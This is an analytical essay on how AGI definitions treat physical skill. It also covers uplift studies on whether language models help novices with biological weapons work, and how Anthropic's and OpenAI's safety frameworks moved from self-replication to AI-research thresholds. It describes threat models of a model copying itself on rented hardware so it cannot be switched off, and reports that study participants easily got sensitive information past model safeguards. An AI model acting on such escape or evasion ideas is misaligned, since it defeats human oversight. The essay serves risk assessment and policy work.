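The gap between the two forecasts doesn't measure only the time added by requiring a robot. The question that requires one also has a much harder conversation test, and the other may still be open because nobody has bothered to test a system on an old video game. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in about 112,000 steps in May 2026, so long games are no longer out of reach for language models. Forecasters also don't seem to expect robots to lag for long. In July, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video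 would sell for under $20,000 before 2030.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the definition with the robot is both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because an AI could do remote jobs or help with research before it could assemble a car. It is too lax because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Both criticisms seem right, and they make the date hard to use. AI could transform office work years before a system meets the definition, or years after.

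Forecasts can differ widely even when they use the same definition. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting political events) used the Metaculus definition and gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2048. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance by 2029. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts probably explains much of the difference.

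### Three definitions without a body

In 2023 Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Physical skills can make a system more general, but the scale doesn't require them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the levels, which run from 0 (no AI) to 5 (superhuman). Level 2, "Competent", requires a system to match the median skilled adult, while the standard for level 4 is "at least 99th percentile of skilled adults". *Levels of AGI* put ChatGPT at level 1.

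Google DeepMind has since given physical abilities a small place in its framework. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide intelligence into ten faculties and propose comparing AI on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Motor control is one item within the faculty of "generation", or producing outputs. They leave touch without a detailed entry because its importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear, though they say it could be very useful in cooking or manufacturing.

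How much motor control then counts depends on the scoring. The simplest method they mention is to combine the results of all the tasks within a faculty. Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 for language, code, speech, computer control and tool use, and 5 for motor control. Its average for generation is

(5 × 95 + 5) ÷ 6 = 80,

which might well beat the median adult, even though the system can barely hold a cup.

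*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves out motor skill and touch. It requires general AI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gives each a weight of 10%, and a system has to score 100% to qualify. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. Physical common sense still counts, but a system can answer the sample question about what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete without ever having handled an object.

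The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others, defines general AI by its performance in non-physical jobs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), general AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in "every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour to run.

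The cost limit can disqualify a system that is able to do the work. In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra took four hours and $55 to put a pen in a pen holder. A person paid $20 an hour could do that in ten seconds for about six cents, so Astra cost roughly 1,000 times as much. The panel's definition excludes such physical tasks, but the cost limit would also disqualify a system that did an accountant's work at 1,000 times the human cost.

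Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. This doesn't mean even odds by 2050, because

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

For the overall probability to be 50%, the conditional forecast must be 62.5%, since 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. The experts gave 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so their forecast reaches 62.5% around 2057.

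The definition without a robot thus produced a date at least 20 years later than the definition with one, so leaving out physical tasks doesn't necessarily bring general AI closer. However, "every" occupation is a very demanding standard, and the panel and the Metaculus forecasters are different people. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of the autumn, and its experts have been too cautious before. They expected AI to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The evaluator METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. In October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

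Some forecasts of general AI do not define it. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will mark the prediction right or wrong a year later.

### The same system under each definition

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, is a good system to apply these definitions to because people have tested it with robot arms as well as text.

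| Definition | Does it require a body? | GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | Yes | No known pass |
| Metaculus, general AI | Yes | No known pass; the model car is a clear obstacle |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | Close, with the Atari game in doubt |
| *Levels of AGI* | No | Probably at least "Competent"; higher in mathematics |
| *A Definition of AGI* | No | Fails unless it can store new long-term memories |
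| Expert panel | No | Almost certainly fails |

The evidence on the two physical tests is fairly direct. Astra still fails most of XDOF's trials with a pair of real arms, and building a detailed model car takes many steps. If each of 100 steps succeeded 95% of the time, the robot would finish about one car in every 170 attempts. Metaculus requires only one car, so a laboratory willing to make many attempts might meet the requirement sooner than the success rate suggests.

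The definitions that don't require physical tasks also disagree with each other. Under *Levels of AGI*, a system can reach a higher level by doing well across many tasks. *A Definition of AGI* doesn't let such strengths make up for a missing ability, so Astra would still score only 90% if it had full marks for everything except storing memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the systems of 2024 and 2025, which failed because the definition requires parity across the whole profile. The panel's definition is even stricter. Wedding planning is a mostly non-physical occupation, so an AI that can't plan a wedding as well as a very good planner isn't general AI, whatever else it has achieved.

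A sceptic doesn't need to cite robots to argue that general AI hasn't arrived. They can point to AI's poor memory, or to a single desk job it can't do. These weaknesses are also better evidence than robots' motor skills of how soon AI could take over desk work.

### Bad bodies or bad brains

Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skill because they wanted to test the mind itself, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That is a good reason if robots fail because their motors and sensors are poor. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asks whether humanoid robots are not yet useful because of bad bodies or bad brains.

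For some chores, robots are limited by their intelligence rather than their hardware. OpenAI's data collectors steered cheap robot arms through folding laundry, so the arms were good enough when a person controlled them. The missing part was deciding how to move, which is mental work. A definition of general AI that excludes the whole task because hardware is difficult also excludes this mental part.

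In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) propose a research programme built around an *embodied Turing test*. An artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. They suggest starting with worms and flies and working up through fish and rodents to primates. The animal can be simulated, in which case weak motors can't be the reason it fails.

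Their argument for testing AI against animals first is that intelligence rests on adaptability and the ability to generalise from a few observations, and that both already exist in the circuits animals use to sense and move, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years. On this view, most of the work of building general AI lies in matching animals, and the remaining step to human level should be "considerably smaller". Brooks argued something similar in 1990, but with a weaker account of what a body is supposed to teach. An animal would soon starve if it learned only which action goes with which picture. A program can master the video game *Breakout* that way, without learning anything about balls and bats, and then fail when someone changes a few pixels.

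Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the 27 authors, has made a similar case in talks and interviews for years. He argues that a house cat understands the physical world better than any language model, since it can plan a jump it has never made. He also points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, whereas companies have needed vast amounts of driving data. In his view, the teenager learns quickly because years of watching the world have taught them how objects behave, so they know that driving off a cliff is a bad idea without having to try it.

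The comparison with a teenager learning to drive is good evidence that machines learn inefficiently, but weaker evidence about what they can eventually do. Waymo's taxis drive without a person at the wheel, though they learned in a way no teenager could. The teenager has also had 16 years of preparation. A language model's training on text and images is also a kind of preparation, and Google's RT-2 needed fewer robot demonstrations because of it.

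Cats understand jumping better than language models do, but they can't follow a recipe. Ranking cats higher overall assumes that physical sense is fundamental and following a recipe is an extra, which is what the two sides disagree about.

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Zador and colleagues wrote that language models kept struggling with causal reasoning and physical common sense because they had no grounding in real-world experience. Four years later, models that learned mostly from text and pictures can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and put a block in a bowl, and nobody had to build an AI with a squirrel's physical abilities first. But Astra usually failed to fit a puzzle piece into its slot, so the claim has held up better for fine physical skill than for reasoning.

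### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) agree with proponents of embodiment that symbols need *grounding*, meaning a consistent connection to something outside the symbols, but deny that this connection requires a body. A program that shuffles words without such a connection doesn't know what any of them refer to. (Shrikanth Narayanan is not the Narayanan who criticised Moravec's paradox.)

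They define intelligence as having four properties and look at what each requires:

- **Motivation** requires a way to tell better states of the world from worse ones, which people or a digital environment can supply.
- **Prediction** doesn't even require grounding, as language models have shown.
- **Understanding cause and effect** requires acting and seeing what changes, but the actions can be digital.
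- **Learning from experience** requires feedback on those actions, which programs already get when they play chess.

Lean illustrates the argument, although Ma and Narayanan don't use it. An AI that writes a proof in Lean can change one line and check whether the proof still passes. This lets the AI learn from something outside its own words without having a body.

Their own example is a language model on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes, build small software tools, see which work pays best and do more of it. A human assistant gets it past websites that block bots, but follows instructions and contributes no ideas. This is a fair picture of an intelligent agent without a body, but the agent can use the assistant's body when it needs one. With a sufficiently obedient assistant, it could pass the coffee test.

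They answer the objection that physical intuition needs a body by saying that this may be true, but that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. They concede more than they need to, writing that learning physical intuition from images and sound would be extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way to get it. They also think artificial intelligence will probably arise first from systems with bodies, because a sufficiently rich digital world is hard to build. Mathematical results from 2026 make that last concession look unnecessary, at least for the kinds of intelligence whose output a computer can check.

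If experience of moving and touching were nearly enough for human-like thought, children with healthy bodies and no language should think much like other children. Lupyan and colleagues cite studies in which deaf children who grew up without a conventional sign language had trouble with spatial reasoning and with working out what other people think. Adults who lose language after a stroke can also do worse on reasoning puzzles that contain no words. But in brain scans, the regions that process language show little activity during many other kinds of thinking, and some neuroscientists take this as a sign that thought doesn't depend on language. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language may help build an ability that later works without it. Their case is plausible, and it counts against the view that language is a small step beyond what a squirrel can do.

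### Correcting an error or moving the goalposts

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that general AI has become a "constantly moving goalpost", because people drop each test once a machine passes it. Leaving out physical tasks, as *Levels of AGI* does, instead makes the definition easier to meet. Critics can fairly be suspicious, because the paper came from a company that builds language models and appeared within a year of ChatGPT, when language models were doing very well and robots were not.

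Definitions of general AI that require no physical tasks long predate ChatGPT. Alan Turing's 1950 test used written conversation. Burnell and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote about systems that rival the human brain and can reason with general knowledge. Shane Legg suggested the term in 2001 for the book that made it popular, which defines it in terms of solving new problems in varied contexts. Neither definition mentions motor skills. Anthony's Metaculus question, which also requires no physical tasks, opened in January 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so its criteria could not have been chosen to favor it.

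People also don't apply the physical standard to each other. Stephen Hawking couldn't have made a cup of coffee in the last decades of his life, and nobody thought he had lost his general intelligence. He grew up able-bodied, which may be relevant to how minds develop, but that is no reason for a definition of general intelligence to require making coffee.

Leaving physical tasks out of the definition corrects an error when the question is how well a machine can think or when it will be able to do desk work. It is deceptive when a company announces general AI under such a definition and lets customers or investors imagine a robot that can do any job. The researcher surveys' standard of "every task" is the right one for that larger claim. Metaculus sensibly runs both questions, one with physical tasks and one without, and makes the criteria public.

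Zador and colleagues should give up the view that matching animal skills is most of the work of building general AI if AI becomes as adaptable as people in open-ended jobs while robots still can't match a squirrel. AI's success in mathematics already counts against this view, but they can fairly wait for evidence from fields where no computer can check the answers. If AI stalled in those fields until robots improved, that would strongly support their view.

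The view that general AI doesn't require physical tasks is harder to test, because part of it is true by definition. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence without physical intuition, so nothing a robot does could refute their statement that intelligence doesn't need it. But evidence against their view could come from comparing two models with the same training on text, one of which also learns from controlling robots. If that model became much better at law or at planning a project, general AI might need a body, even under a definition that doesn't mention one. OpenAI now has its robotics researchers inside its main research group and could run something close to this experiment.

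## Laboratory hand skills as a barrier to biological weapons

AI companies worry that a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, because an AI without a body can still advise a person who has one. A common reply is that a novice who has never worked in a laboratory will ruin the experiment, even if the model's advice on the biology is correct. People who make this argument, like those who point to clumsy robots, treat missing physical skill as a reason not to worry about an AI with extensive knowledge. But here the skill is missing in a person, who can learn it.

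Researchers test the argument by measuring *uplift*, the extra success people have at a task because an AI helped them.

### What written instructions leave out

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people find hard to put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea in the natural sciences to Michael Polanyi, who argued in the 1960s that scientists rely on learned practices and unstated standards as well as on explicit methods. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of a written procedure that says to do something "gently". How gently depends on the sample and the equipment, and experienced biologists judge it by feel.

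Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that a lack of such knowledge held back past weapons programmes more than a lack of technology did. In one Soviet case, a Russian institute designed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to achieve production. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work alongside them, and adapting the instructions to the new site took three more years of experiments.

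Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes teams that know more together than their members do separately, so that much of the knowledge is lost when the team breaks up. The secrecy that protects covert groups from the police also makes it harder for them to learn.

Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was a deadly agent from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Olvera attributes the failure to a series of mistakes that people with experience of those steps would have caught. One reader, who had worked with DNA, thought the essay exaggerated how much skill such work takes and blamed the cult's failure on "freakish incompetence".

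These cases are good evidence that money and documents were not enough. They are weaker evidence about someone with a language model, because neither the factory nor the cult could ask an adviser at any hour why an experiment had failed. The scientists who travelled to Kazakhstan presumably brought both advice and practical skill, and a model could supply only the advice. The factory was also trying to produce a weapon for a superpower, a much larger task than a small group would face.

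### RAND's challenge

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give false comfort when they assume that a novice will fail for lack of tacit knowledge. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which is the best-known criticism of that assumption.

Brent and McKelvey's first example is a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* says he had no real scientific training and learned from material he found online, and that his notes show him choosing between alternatives and dealing with unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey say his work was more complex than the laboratory handling of animal viruses. They also talked with three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a virus. They argue that what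 people call tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities, and that a model can put much of it into words.

The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can learn a dangerous craft from text. But people study him because he succeeded, so we can't infer from his notes whether one in two such people would succeed or one in 10,000. He also had no AI to help him, so his case suggests that the barrier is low but doesn't show that AI lowers it. The conversations do concern AI, but they were a test of whether the advice was right, not of whether a novice could carry it out.

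Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds that this argument defines tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that nobody has yet written down. Novices can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. Even perfect advice doesn't give them the skill to follow it or to adapt it to their own equipment. Producing an agent is also only an early stage in making a weapon, and the later stages need different expertise.

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, take RAND's side on the simpler skills. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate how long various laboratory abilities take to acquire:

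| Ability | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of a new kind of failure | Years |

These estimates come from the team's combined experience of about 60 years in the laboratory, not from an experiment. If they are roughly right, they weaken the argument that hand skills are a barrier, because the most manual abilities are the quickest to learn. The abilities that take years mostly involve judgement, which a language model might be able to supply.

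Jia and colleagues think the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a working weapon needs nearly all the skills in the table and an organisation to coordinate them.

### Plans on paper and questions on a screen

The first uplift studies didn't involve a laboratory. In RAND (2024), teams of researchers played attackers and wrote operational plans, which experts then scored. The teams were randomly assigned either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 and 100 participants. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, and OpenAI found at most a mild improvement in accuracy that could have been due to chance.

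*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that access to the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. That was a fair reading of the evidence, but the finding applied only to those models and soon went out of date.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, contains questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, often with a photograph. Its writers looked for practical questions whose answers aren't on the internet. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026).

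The experts' score sounds worse than it is. In this format, a person has to pick out every correct statement from a list of between four and ten, and one mistake loses the question. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would get a list of five entirely right

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22, or 22% of the time.

The experts knew a good deal, but o3 outscored them on the test. Companies still used the test in late 2026, though not always in full. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that need images. This may matter because much laboratory judgement is visual.

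The test measures a model's knowledge, but a novice has to prompt the model to get that knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement reduced the models' accuracy.

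### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest test of whether people can turn this knowledge into hand skills, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

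Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions or help. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that used harmless substitutes to simulate the work of making a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
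|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row gives the result that the researchers had chosen in advance as their main test, and it shows no benefit from models. The benefit in the last row is statistically significant, but it is one of many comparisons and leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions. Participants with models also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they designed after seeing the data, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

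Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Watching someone do a task seems to convey some of what text leaves out, and anyone can watch a video without AI.

### What a null result can and cannot rule out

Fewer than 7% of each group completed the core tasks, so few that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the people with models would succeed. A separate panel of experts and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%.

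After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated how likely it was to detect effects of different sizes. The middle column shows those effect sizes as success rates, using the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline.

| If models... | Success with models would be | Chance that the trial detects it |
|---|---|---|
| doubled the odds of success | 12.3% | 36% |
| tripled the odds of success | 17.4% | 73% |

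Bayes' rule shows how much to conclude from the null result. Take someone who gives equal credence to two possibilities, that models make no difference and that they double the odds. A null result has a probability of about 0.95 under the first and 0.64 under the second, so the credence in doubling should fall from 50% to

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

If the second possibility is that models triple the odds, the credence falls to 22%. This calculation uses only the lack of a significant difference. The group with models did slightly worse on the core tasks, which counts a little more against a large effect. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn ordinary novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they gave no help.

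By the standard formula, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that even small studies of this kind can take months to plan and run. The models tested are old by the time the results are published.

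The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. They had four hours of training in how to use them, and 40% never uploaded a picture to a model. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, some tasks were simplified, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker might be more motivated and have longer than eight weeks.

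More than half of the novices in the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, although experts had expected the task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Very few completed the whole core sequence. Hand skill seems to matter much more for some tasks than for others, so it is a mistake to treat it as a single barrier.

### Clumsy hands or wrong advice

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the trial's chat logs and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They looked at a task in which participants first had to choose the right materials from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then do the laboratory work.

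By the new count, 29 people in the group with models started the laboratory work with materials and a method that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. At most 17 people therefore failed only because of what happened at the bench. The original analysis implied 44, because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

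Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 may also have been the more able participants, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general. Even so, the finding changes what the trial shows about hand skills, because much of the failure came before anyone needed them, and the models had often given incorrect advice.

This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on one point, since the novices didn't notice that the advice was wrong. But it also makes her view less reassuring, because developers can correct a model's advice much faster than a novice can gain years of experience. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but no group seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar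 size with the newer models.

Newer models still have weaknesses that would matter in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, and asked each agent what the scientists should do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well and often chose correctly after a one-sentence hint, so they had the knowledge but didn't apply it without prompting. A novice, unlike an expert, probably wouldn't know which hint to give.

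### Anthropic's decision to assume the worst

AI companies have to decide on safeguards before such questions are settled. Anthropic's policy sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards must be in place, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. The people in the definition are much like the participants in Active Site's trial. (In March 2025 Anthropic added a further threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.)

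In May 2025, before the trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists the tests behind the decision, including trials in which people planned how to acquire a weapon, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and virology questions. The new model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of them. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. It said its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed.

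Ho and Berg examined whether the tests justified this decision and found some of them hard to interpret. In the planning trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and one of Anthropic's thresholds for serious concern was a fivefold improvement, or 125%. Anthropic hadn't explained how high scores could go. None of the companies' tests covered physical skill or access to a laboratory, the two things sceptics care about most. Ho and Berg still concluded that the decision was largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and nothing available could rule it out.

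That conclusion is reasonable because wrongly leaving safeguards off would do far more harm than wrongly adding them. Suppose the safeguards impose a loss of one unit, and leaving them off would lead to an expected loss of 50 units if the model does give this kind of help. If the safeguards prevent the whole loss, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model gives such help is above 1 in 50, or 2%. A null result that lowers someone's estimate from 50% to 40% would not change the decision. A sceptic would have to show that the chance is tiny, and novices' hand skills are too uncertain to show that.

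The loss may also depend on how well the models' safeguards work. In the on-screen study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. Few of them used Claude Opus 4, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's stronger safeguards.

If a company keeps safeguards in place until it can rule out a risk, it may never lift them. Where trials are too small to exclude moderate uplift and the models keep changing, the safeguards could indefinitely restrict even biologists with good reasons for asking. For a similar reason, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns against regulation that starts from worst cases. Anthropic describes its measures as narrowly focused on certain weapons-related tasks, which limits the burden on legitimate research.

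### People who already have the hands

The need for laboratory hand skills is reassuring only about novices, because trained scientists already have those skills and can also spot bad advice. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported dangerous work (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). In an interview with Wiblin, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange argues that the field has concentrated too much on novices, and that the greater danger comes from people and groups between novices and major state programmes. AI might raise their chance of success by a smaller proportion, but that chance would be much higher to begin with. For example, doubling a 1% chance adds one percentage point, while raising a 30% chance by a tenth adds three.

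Clumsy robots offer no protection while people do the laboratory work themselves, but robot skill may start to matter if automated laboratories can do the work that novices can't. AI models are already useful for planning experiments. OpenAI and a biosecurity start-up had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory method over several rounds of real experiments. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* includes a test of writing code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have beaten the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks.

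The machines themselves are less dependable. In *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot attempted a 20-step laboratory task and a 31-step one. It completed them in 66% and 58% of attempts, or about 98% per step if every step is equally hard. That is good for a robot, but people had reviewed the procedures and taught it skills it lacked.

Olvera points out that today's automated laboratories are built for particular projects and that experts must recalibrate them for each new one. No legitimate laboratory would knowingly do the most dangerous steps for a customer. But even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed thought that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. Robot skill would then directly measure part of the danger, and the measure to watch would be how well laboratory robots perform procedures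 that nobody has set them up for.

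## Autonomy and AI-research thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies also set capability thresholds for dangers other than biological weapons, including the loss of human control over AI. In 2023, the main warning sign they looked for was a model's ability to copy itself and survive on the internet. By 2026, it was the ability to speed up AI research. Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is, so both abilities serve as proxies, much as folding laundry was a proxy for AI progress.

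### How a framework works

A *safety framework* is a company's plan for handling severe dangers that its models may pose in future. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. They work in roughly this way:

1. The company names a capability that could lead to severe harm.
2. It tests new models for that capability.
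3. If a model has the capability, or if the company can't rule it out, the company must add a stronger safeguard, such as a filter for dangerous answers or better protection against theft of the model.

Capability thresholds don't require anyone to predict when a capability will arrive, which is an advantage because experts have been bad at predicting when AI would be able to do laundry or prove theorems. But the company has to pick the right capability and notice when a model has it.

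It turned out to be difficult to notice when a model was approaching a threshold. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, with a sixfold margin in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) so that staff would see a threshold coming. After a year, Anthropic admitted that one round of tests had finished three days late and that the tests in one area had not been designed to provide the margin. Nobody could confidently predict how much a larger model would improve. The next version of the policy dropped the fixed margin and allowed six months between rounds. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month deadline had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

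OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement under its *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025. According to The Decoder, a danger must meet five conditions before OpenAI tracks it, including that it can be measured. OpenAI puts less well understood dangers into separate research categories. Requiring dangers to be measurable is sensible for a policy that relies on tests, but it means the list of tracked dangers depends partly on what is easy to measure.

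### Why self-replication lost its place

A model that could earn money, rent computers and run copies of itself would be hard to switch off, because someone would have to find every copy. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated this ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, also included a capability level for a model that could keep copies of itself running on rented hardware.

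In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded self-replication to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare faster, but would not automatically apply safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It no longer thought that self-replication, at the level it had first considered, justified the stronger safeguards.

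The same revision added a threshold for AI research. Anthropic feared that models able to advance AI development could speed up progress so much that the company could not keep up with assessing the risks. Such models might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields, such as weapons development.

| Date | What changed | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint; AI research becomes a threshold | Self-replication alone did not justify stronger safeguards; AI research could outpace risk assessment |
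| March 2025 | Two levels for AI research: automating entry-level work, and dramatically speeding up progress | To clarify which abilities need safeguards beyond the existing ones |
| February 2026 | A full rewrite, with a threshold of two years' progress in one | Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold |
| April 2026 | "Doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers could take the wording either way |
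| July 2026 | A steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would be much slower without AI | The threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement |

Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic warned that ruling out the lower of the two 2025 levels was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. By July, it described the threshold as "difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something people can measure.

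OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it gave AI self-improvement its own category and moved self-replication to the research categories. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. In May 2026, it added a separate document on its legal obligations in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

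### What counts as doubling the pace

Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic reaches the AI-research threshold in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that it observes or expects AI progress at double the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI. In the second case, automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

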